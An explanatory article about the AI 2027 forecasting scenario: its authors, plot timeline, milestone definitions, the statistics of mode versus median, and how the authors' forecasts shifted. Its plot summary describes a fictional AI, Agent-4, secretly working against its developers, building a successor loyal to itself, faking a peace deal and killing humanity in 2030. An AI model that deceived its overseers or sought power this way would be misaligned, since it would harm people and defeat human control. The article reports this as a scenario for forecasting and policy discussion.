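# The year in the title of AI 2027: most likely date, median date and how the forecast was misread

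## What is AI 2027, and what happens in it when?

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story of how artificial intelligence might develop in the near future, with a month or year attached to each event. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and within months become far more capable than any human. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill humanity in 2030.

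Much of the later argument about the scenario is about the year in its title. The authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year, but their median dates were later, and some readers took 2027 for a confident prediction.

### Who wrote it, and how

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from launch week. His standing as a forecaster rested largely on an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted that models would reason in written steps, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips and that a training run would cost $100 million. Alexander, a well-known blogger, praised that record in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex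 Ten, but also listed some misses. The export controls came in late 2022, earlier than the mid-2024 date Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. AI 2027 was the sequel he had promised in 2021.

Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean, who was then finishing his degrees at Harvard, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. These three and Kokotajlo supplied the content, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts in a livelier style and took no credit for the forecast.

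AI 2027 took more than a year to write. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024 and said it was mostly his own work, with some help from Kokotajlo. The authors started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the result away and started over, many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group of eight to fourteen people spends four hours playing out the arrival of advanced AI.

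The team finished the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then added the "slowdown" ending to show how things might go well from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they also had two endings because they feared a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

### The plot, with its dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American AI developer is in the lead, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain bets on AI that speeds up AI research, which drives the rest of the story. *AI 2027* measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes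 from added computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

| Date in the story | Event | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | "Coding Automation": the model Agent-1 assists OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 comes close to the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
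| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain and the US government choose between racing and slowing down | |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher (race ending) | 250 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence (race ending) | 2,000 |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills humanity (race ending) | |

Coding is only partly automated in early 2026, although the chapter for that period is titled "Coding Automation." Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple tasks that take a long time, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. Full automation of coding comes a year later, in March 2027, when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 equates this workforce with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times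 normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding labor brings diminishing returns once other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

Superintelligence arrives nine months later. AI 2027 first estimates how long each step toward it would take if only humans worked on the software, then how much AI help would shorten that time. Since the help improves at every step, the steps get shorter. This feedback, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion, is why so much of the story falls within one calendar year.

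The two endings of the AI Futures Project's scenario split in October 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain have found signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower has leaked their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to do so. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and by December the new system is advising senior officials in Washington. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The number of robots grows rapidly through 2028, and in 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace deal. In mid-2030 the AI produced by the deal releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

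Two and a half years pass between superintelligence and extinction. Lifland says this is because the AIs are in no hurry and want to be nearly certain they can survive without people before moving against them.

In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models whose reasoning humans can read. This delays superintelligence until April 2028. Humanity survives and begins to settle the solar system, but by then a small committee of executives and officials has gained enormous power.

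The year in the title refers to the automation of AI research. In the race ending, superintelligence also arrives in 2027, a few weeks before the end of the year. Humanity survives past 2027 in both endings, and in his launch summary Alexander likewise put a move against humans at 2030 at the earliest.

### Four milestones

"AI arrives in 2027" could mean several things, and the authors have changed their main milestone since publication. Readers need four terms to follow the forecasts.

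The milestone used in 2025 was the **superhuman coder (SC)**, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would need to run 3,000 of these agents.

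The **Automated Coder (AC)** replaced the SC as the headline milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model released that December. An AC is easier to build than an SC. AIs working alone, again on 5% of the company's computing power, need only be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Our firm of 100 engineers reaches it once the AIs match the output of the 100. A forecast for an SC does not carry over directly to an AC, or the reverse, so anyone who compares the group's dates from 2025 and 2026 has to allow for the change.

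**TED-AI**, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The authors find the more familiar term AGI (artificial general intelligence) too vague for exact work, but they use it to mean TED-AI when they chart how their AGI forecasts have changed over the years.

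**Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" to mean that the gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

### A best guess, and one of many possible futures

The foreword to AI 2027 calls the story its authors' "best guess" at what superhuman AI might bring and gives their goal as "predictive accuracy". It also says that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures", and in the PDF edition Kokotajlo and colleagues add that much of the story is guesswork.

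These statements are compatible because a story can follow the authors' best guess at every important turn and still be very unlikely as a whole. Each added detail is one more thing that might not happen. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the outcomes it thought most likely for large matters, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs would share human goals, and then filled in details it knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

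AI 2027 includes some strange events rather than only the most likely event for each month. Lifland supposed that something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three, so the scenario would be unrealistically quiet. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had probably still included too few strange events.

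The authors also became less confident in their forecast from 2027, the title year. Up to the end of 2026 they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the forecast depends mainly on how AI affects AI research, which they warned is much less predictable. They thought it plausible that the progress they describe for 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project explains that their tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the story because this is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

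A launch-week column in The Star said the authors were trying to predict AI's next wave, then in the next sentence called the result a "detailed fictional scenario". Depending on which description they remember, readers may come away with a date for superhuman AI or not take the date seriously at all. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built.

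### Mode, median and percentile

Forecasters who are unsure of a date can spread their belief over many dates. The result is a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to each period in which the event might happen. People usually quote only one or two numbers from it, and the dispute over 2027 is largely about which number they quoted. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the two that matter most:

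- The **mode**, or modal year, is the single year in which the forecaster thinks the milestone most likely to arrive.
- The **median** is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

The 10th **percentile** of a forecast is the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened, and the median is the 50th percentile. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, so he saw a 10% chance that the milestone would come after 2085.

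The year in the scenario's title is close to the one Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely for AGI. In a footnote to the launch text, they wrote that the story depicts "something like our mode" and that their median date was somewhat later.

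## How can the most likely year come years before the median?

The date of a milestone that nobody has reached yet can't be in the past, but it could be decades away. The probability in a forecast therefore typically climbs to a peak within a few years and then falls slowly in a long tail, a shape statisticians call right-skewed. The most likely year, or mode, is at the peak. The median is the date with half of the probability on each side, so the long tail makes it later than the mode.

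Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder has a long tail of later years. Its 10th percentile is five years before the median, and its 90th percentile is more than 52 years after it.

### A worked example

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for uncertain waiting times. A wait follows it if the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The distribution is symmetric in ratios, so the milestone is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it.

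Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions for most of the inputs to their 2025 models. One input was the extra time AI coders would need to become fast and cheap enough to count as superhuman. Lifland's median for it was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. Both ends of that interval differ from the median by a factor of about seven, but the lower end is about six months below the median and the upper end is about 41 months above it.

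Let μ be the mean of the logarithm of the wait and σ its standard deviation, which measures how unsure the forecaster is. Three formulas then give the summary numbers:

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The mean is the average of all possible waits, weighted by their probability. Any uncertainty makes σ² greater than zero, so the mode comes first, the median second and the mean last.

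Take a forecaster in April 2025 with a median wait of five years and a σ of 0.9. These numbers are an illustration and not the forecast of any AI 2027 author. The mode is 5 × exp(−0.81), or 2.2 years, which falls in mid-2027. The median is April 2030. The mean is 5 × exp(0.405), or 7.5 years, which falls in late 2032. The same forecast gives these chances for each calendar year:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by its end |
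|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 13% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031 | 7% | 63% |
| 2032 | 6% | 69% |

The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks the milestone is three times as likely to come after 2027 as by the end of it. The peak is also quite flat, with 2028 only about one percentage point behind and 2026 and 2029 not far below. If the forecaster's median wait grows from five years to six and σ stays the same, 2027 and 2028 tie at about 11% each. A small change in the forecast can therefore change the most likely year, and a larger one can leave it the same, depending on how close the top years' probabilities were before the change.

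The mode also moves when a forecaster keeps the same median but becomes less sure of it:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Early 2029 | April 2030 | Late 2030 |
| 0.9 | Mid-2027 | April 2030 | Late 2032 |
| 1.2 | Mid-2026 | April 2030 | Mid-2035 |

The least certain of these three forecasters has the earliest mode but also gives a 10% chance that the milestone will come after mid-2048. In a right-skewed forecast, an early mode can result from uncertainty, though people tend to read an early date as a confident one.

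The number a forecaster should report depends on how misses are penalized. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (Vehtari, 2021) matches the mode, median and mean to different penalties. The mode is best if all misses are equally bad, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the miss, and the mean if it grows with the square of the miss. In the example, 2027 is the best bet for a single calendar year, though it would lose about 87% of the time, and April 2030 is the date that would be off by the fewest years on average.

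### The mode depends on the scale

The chart in the example shows probability per year of waiting. If the forecaster redraws it with the logarithm of the wait on the horizontal axis, the peak moves later, even though the beliefs are the same. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale stand for equal ratios, so the stretch from one year to two is as wide as the stretch from five years to ten. This squeezes the later years together and packs their probability more densely.

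In the example, the logarithm of the wait follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks at the logarithm of five years. The most likely value on this scale therefore corresponds to April 2030 instead of mid-2027. The median is the same on both scales because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the waits, so there is still a 50% chance that the wait is shorter than five years.

Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, gives an example from particle physics. Physicists can describe an unstable particle by its mean lifetime or by its decay rate, which is one divided by the lifetime. If they estimate each by its most probable value, the estimated lifetime will not be one divided by the estimated rate, but it will be if they use the median.

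A forecaster could also consider the speed of AI progress instead of the wait, measuring speed as the share of the remaining distance that developers cover in an average year. In the example, the most probable speed is about 9% a year. At that speed, developers would reach the milestone in 11.2 years, in mid-2036. The same beliefs therefore peak in mid-2027, April 2030 or mid-2036, depending on whether the forecaster charts the wait, its logarithm or the speed.

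People plan by the calendar, so calendar time is a sensible scale for this kind of forecast. But the most likely date still depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. If the example forecaster groups the years in pairs that start in even years, 2026–27 is the most likely pair at 24%, ahead of 2028–29 at 22%. If the pairs start in odd years, 2027–28 is the most likely at 25%. If the forecaster lists single years up to 2030 and adds the option "2031 or later", that last option is by far the most likely at 44%.

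### Stories built one step at a time

Scenario writing can also lead to an early date. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 response to AI 2027 that its step-by-step method tends to produce a story in which too little goes wrong. Harms compared this to the planning fallacy, the tendency of people renovating a house or writing software to plan as if there will be no setbacks.

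Harms's examples of setbacks included tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan, a major terrorist attack, an important chief executive being exposed as a criminal, and harsh new laws. As with Lifland's very strange events, a writer looking for the most plausible next step will leave out each of these, though at least one is likely to happen. Harms granted that surprises such as a hardware breakthrough can also speed things up, but thought good surprises could not save as much time as bad ones could add.

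Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening on time, regardless of whether the others do. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every step will write a story in which all ten happen on time, but the chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The story without delays is still more likely than any other single story. The chance that only the fourth step is late, for example, is less than 3%. But there are ten stories with one delay and 45 with two. Together, those 45 have a 30% chance, which makes two the most likely number of delays. If each delay adds six months, the most likely story ends a year before the most likely date.

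So a story made of likely steps can be too early even as a guide to the mode, the single most likely year. Harms did not separate such a story from the mode, and described a most likely story that ends in loss of human control around the end of 2027, with the median at 2030 or 2031. The difference may not have mattered much for AI 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic ran simulations that covered many paths, and 2027 was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder in all of their model-based forecasts. Forecasters outside the project had a similar gap between mode and median. The public AGI forecasts that Harms cited from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold peaked in 2027 or at its very end and had their median in 2031.

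The ten-step calculation is crude. It treats the steps as independent, when in reality one war could delay five of them together. If delays shared causes like this, the chance of no delays at all would be higher than 11%. Some steps will also finish early and make up for delays in others. Project planners use simulations to account for these complications.

*Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US Government Accountability Office, applies the method to building a house. Each job gets a shortest, a most likely and a longest duration, such as three, four and six days for hanging the drywall. A schedule with one fixed duration for each job gives a finish date of February 10. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, drawing the durations at random from their ranges. The house is finished by February 10 in only about 7% of the runs. The expected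 finish date is February 25, and there is a 70% chance of finishing by March 2.

Early finishes help less when several jobs must all be done before the next can start, because the last one sets the date. If two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, according to GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*. With a third such test, it falls to 22%. The same would hold for an AI company that needs its new data center, chips and training method to be ready together.

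The main chart of the April 2025 forecast also leaves out some of the interruptions on Harms's list. Lifland and Jurkovic drew it assuming no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Allowing for such events would move the median more than the mode. If the forecaster in the worked example adds a 25% chance of an interruption that causes a delay of five years, the median moves from April 2030 to late 2031. The peak remains in mid-2027 because the other 75% of cases are unchanged and still account for the high point of the chart.

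### Running a model with median inputs

The AI Futures Project publishes a third kind of date, the "arrival date with median parameters", which is neither a mode nor, strictly, a median.

The group's forecasting models calculate a date from uncertain inputs, such as how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete is doubling. A forecaster can run such a model in two ways. One is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer many times draws a random value for every input from the range the forecaster considers plausible and calculates the resulting date. These dates form a distribution, from which the forecaster can read the median. The other way is to set every input to its own median and run the model once.

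With a single input, the two methods agree as long as raising it always moves the date in the same direction, but with several inputs they can disagree. For example, a milestone might require two steps, one after the other, each equally likely to take one, two or four years. The median for each step is two years, so the single run gives a total of four. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 years, and their median is five. A single four-year step pushes the total above four years, even if the other step takes only one.

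The gap disappears in this example if both steps are always short, medium or long together, because the total can then only be two, four or eight years. Lifland and Jurkovic linked the steps this way in one of their models, though less tightly. They reasoned that if one of the remaining capabilities proved hard to achieve, the others probably would too.

A single run also has to use one of several possible trends, which have no sensible midpoint. In the simpler of the two April 2025 models, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling at a steady pace, a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up and a 10% chance that they would slow down. With the other inputs at their medians, the date for a superhuman coder is January 2027 if the doublings speed up and September 2028, 20 months later, if the pace is steady, according to *AI Futures Timelines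 and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the group's later model.

The later model has a similar problem with the intelligence explosion. Once AI does all of the research, its judgment about which experiments to run may keep improving, and these improvements alone might make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. In the run with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, an outcome that someone who looked only at the median run would miss.

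*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the group's old and new models using single runs with median parameters, "for ease of reasoning". A single run has one date and one course of events, so the modelers can change an assumption and see how many months it adds. That is much harder to follow across thousands of simulated futures. But the date from such a run is easy to mistake for the median date across all simulations, and the AI Futures Project warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. Several newspapers later compared a median-parameter date from the new model with the most likely year from the old forecast, and reported the difference as a delay.

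## What dates did the authors give in April 2025, and why did the story stay in 2027?

Of the five people who wrote AI 2027, only Lifland appears in the forecast table that came with it. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines supplement with him, was not an author of the scenario. Nor were the three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, whose combined estimate is in the last column. Lifland and Jurkovic gave these medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets:

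| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | **2030** (2026 to after 2050) | **2028** (2026 to 2040) | **2033** (2027 to after 2050) |

An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so Lifland saw at least a 10% chance that the superhuman coder would come after 2050. Three of the medians are 2027, all in the rows for the models. The last row gives the forecasters' views after allowing for things the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. The medians in that row are all one to six years after 2027. The supplement's main chart also applies only if no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown interrupts progress.

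### Where the numbers came from

The time-horizon model extends a trend that METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had just reported. METR measures the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled human needs for them. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, but they disagreed widely about how long the tasks had to be before an AI that could do them would be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half, while Lifland's median was ten years.

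At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's target is ten doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's is sixteen. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, sixteen take six years and end in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 37 months and end in spring 2028. Using AI to speed up AI research then brings the date forward, and the median in Lifland's simulations was 2027.

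Lifland told AXRP that he thought the doublings would probably speed up, but he gave that possibility the same weight as a steady trend because he had little data and many people disagreed with him.

The other model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR had compared AIs with human experts. The forecasters estimated when AIs would reach roughly the level of the best humans on these tasks. They then added time for seven gaps between doing well on the test and doing the job at a leading AI company. The gaps included working in very large codebases and working without ready-made tests and detailed instructions.

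The medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch, at the 2024 pace of progress. Much of the difference comes from the gap for working without outside feedback, which Jurkovic expected to take three months, Lifland six and FutureSearch more than 18. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the gaps in task length and in cost and speed, and wrote that they had estimated the others, including this one, much less rigorously.

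The two models gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028. He moved his own median to 2030 because the framework might be poor or miss important factors, and because other ways of thinking about the question pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project.

### How likely did the authors think 2027 was?

The table has no column for Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the rest of the team, himself included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Lifland has said that every author gave at least about a 20% chance of arrival by 2027. Kokotajlo later put the figure at about 40% by the end of that year.

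The published intervals allow a rough check on these numbers. A lognormal curve, the right-skewed shape from the worked example, gives a 28% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 when fitted to Lifland's 10th percentile in mid-2026 and his median in mid-2030. The same method gives 41% for Jurkovic and 14% for FutureSearch. The table lists only whole years, so these estimates could easily be off by five points or more. For example, moving Lifland's 10th percentile to the end of 2026 would lower his 28% to 23%.

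Still, the estimates agree with what the authors said. Lifland's is above the 20% minimum. Jurkovic had the same median year as Kokotajlo, though for an easier milestone, and his chance for 2027, as estimated from the curve, is nearly the same. Only the outside forecasters were below 20%.

In the launch post, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". He meant a future that moves faster than about 80% of those the team thought possible, which leaves a 20% chance that events go at least that fast. This fits the authors with the lowest figures. It fits Lifland particularly well if judged by when the superhuman coder arrives, which is March 2027 in the story, because his curve gives 19% by the end of that month.

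Alexander's phrase fairly describes the team as a whole, whose members disagreed, but it fits Kokotajlo, the lead author, less well. His 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would put the story at about the 60th percentile for speed. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the race ending also has superintelligence by December, which is less likely than AGI alone. But he plainly thought the story's pace was much closer to an even bet than the phrase suggests.

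Alexander also called 2027 Kokotajlo's "modal prediction" in the same paragraph. The two descriptions are compatible because the most likely year can also be an early one, as in the earlier worked example.

### How the team settled on 2027

The authors did not start from the most likely year. They started from Kokotajlo's median, which had been 2027 since late 2022. The AI Futures Project has published a history of the AGI medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland, which can be set beside the progress of the draft:

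| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Work on the first draft begins |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Larsen joins |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | A complete draft exists |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | Editing and rewriting |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication |

Lifland told the podcast AXRP how Kokotajlo was reasoning in early 2024. AIs already seemed very good at most things except long tasks, where they had to plan, notice their own mistakes and recover from them. Kokotajlo thought companies had barely begun to train for this, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark that would remain unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued.

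His median was still 2027 in January 2025. In February he moved it to 2028, mainly, he wrote, because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. He suspected he was receptive to it because of recent events, including a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

The scenario's lead author concluded from research for its supplement that his median should be later than the date in the story. Lifland's median moved three years earlier between mid-2024 and December, because early versions of the models gave sooner dates than he expected. The gap between the two men's medians shrank from eleven years when they began to three when they published.

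By February the team had a complete draft and was revising it based on comments. Lifland told AXRP that they could still adjust the computing power figures fairly easily, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a lot of work". Alexander's launch post said they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change".

The authors kept the date for the second reason, and felt able to because of the first. If Kokotajlo's most likely year had also moved, they would have had to either rewrite the story or publish one that its lead author no longer considered the most likely.

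Changing the year would have required changing the story. It ties AI progress to the number of chips in use, the state of Chinese espionage and the attention of the White House, all of which would be different a year later. The pace would probably have to change too. Lifland told AXRP that the authors are uncertain about when coding will be automated and how fast AI will improve afterwards for much the same reason, which is that they don't know how much capability companies get for a given amount of computing power and research. If coding is automated soon, that is a sign that capability takes relatively little of either, and the later steps should be quick. If it takes until 2030, they should on average be slower. A scenario set in 2030 would therefore need a different intelligence explosion, which is the center of the plot.

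The story would have needed more than one rewrite, because Kokotajlo's forecasts kept changing after publication. In early 2026, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

The supplement had little to do with the choice of year, because the team chose 2027 before running the simulation. Lifland told AXRP that he worked on the timelines forecast near the end of the project, and that it mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The related forecast of how fast AI would improve after coding is automated did affect the story somewhat, since the authors used it to space out the milestones. The timelines forecast isn't worthless, but the 2027 dates in the story and the table aren't quite separate evidence, because the same small group produced both and already had that year in mind.

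### Why one author's view set the date

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors later explained that the scenario was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than writing it by committee. The team had few strong disagreements. The others were happy to work on a 2027 scenario because they found the year plausible and close enough to their own most likely year. The co-author acknowledged that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their views, but had not really considered it at the time.

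Setting the story at the midpoint between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians would also have caused difficulties. That midpoint was 2032 or 2033 when drafting began in January 2024, but 2029 or 2030 by publication. In early 2025 the team would have faced moving the story about three years earlier, a larger correction than the one-year slip in the other direction that it decided to ignore.

Kokotajlo expected AGI soon because he thought more training would supply the one missing skill. Someone who expects it in 2038 presumably thinks that several things are missing, or that the one skill is very hard. A story based on either view would at least be consistent. An averaged story, set halfway between those dates, might have to explain the delay in a way that neither author believes.

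The drawback of this choice was that the date came from a team member with some of the shortest timelines. Readers saw five names at the top of the page and the phrase "our best guess" in the foreword, so they could take the date as the whole team's view. Whether the authors should have chosen a later year, or a title without one, is a separate dispute.

### What a reader could learn on publication day

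The earliest warning on the website was the first footnote, attached to the second sentence of the foreword, right after the words about a best guess. There the AI Futures Project called the story something like the authors' mode and their median "somewhat longer". It also mentioned some disagreement among the authors and linked to the timelines forecast.

The footnote was very well placed, but it gave no dates. "Somewhat longer" meant about one year longer for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. Readers also had to know that a mode can come well before a median, and most people who read a long story online do not open the footnotes.

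A later footnote in the same foreword contained a more modest claim, that superintelligence could plausibly arrive by the end of the decade. This was closer than the title to the range of the authors' medians, but the footnote was a reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts as hype, so readers were unlikely to look there for a correction to the date.

Readers who followed the link to the supplement found a table of dates and intervals near the top of the page. It was the most exact statement available, and it showed that Lifland's own median was 2030. But the dates were for the superhuman coder, not AGI, the table was in a technical document, and its first row showed 2027 twice. It also left out Kokotajlo's 2028, the number that mattered most for the story.

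The scenario's main text was less helpful. At launch, an expandable box in the March 2027 chapter, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", told readers that all the forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The AI Futures Project did not add until December 2025 that the medians were slightly longer and that Lifland's had been 2030. Another box, at the end of 2026 in the story, describes the AIs' progress during 2027 from research engineer to better than all humans at everything and calls this "roughly our median guess". The phrase refers to how long that progress takes once it starts, but a reader in a hurry could take it to mean that 2027 was the median date, contrary to the first footnote.

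Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten showed most clearly that not everyone on the team expected 2027. Its subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the post, he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, answered "Sort of no", and explained the shift in Kokotajlo's median. He also hoped the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline" seem plausible, which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030.

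Even this post was inconsistent. Its plot summary begins with "we think" but then describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 as something that will happen, and the qualifications come only afterward. The larger problem was that the post was on Alexander's blog. His regular readers saw the subtitle first, but people who found the scenario through a shared link or a news story had no particular reason to go there. Some of them may have heard the later date elsewhere, since Kokotajlo says he mentioned his slightly longer timelines in several interviews, the first with the journalist Kevin Roose.

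The authors did not hide their medians, and a careful reader could have found most of them within a few minutes, but putting them together took some effort. Kokotajlo's date was in the blog post, Lifland's was in the supplement, and the footnote explaining how both dates related to the story included neither. In 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians "very prominently".

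## How have the authors' forecasts moved since publication?

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo pushed his median date for AGI back by about two and a half years, and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. Both then moved their dates earlier during 2026, and by November they thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

The table shows the authors' medians for AGI (that is, TED-AI) and for the Automated Coder (AC). Most of the AGI medians come from the AI Futures Project's history of these forecasts.

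| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

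The AGI dates for April 2026 are calculated from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts both medians about 1.5 years sooner than before. When a forecaster named only a year, the group plots the middle of that year. Lifland's change from 2035 to January 2035 therefore counts as a six-month move, though he may only have become more precise. His AC median at the end of December was mid-2032, slightly later than the one in the table.

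### Which dates can be compared

The AGI columns are the safest to read from top to bottom, because the milestone stays the same. The coding forecasts are harder to compare because the milestone changed. In April 2025 Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and in January 2026 his median for the AC was early 2032. The AC is the easier milestone, so his date for the superhuman coder must have moved back by at least the roughly two years between those medians, and probably further.

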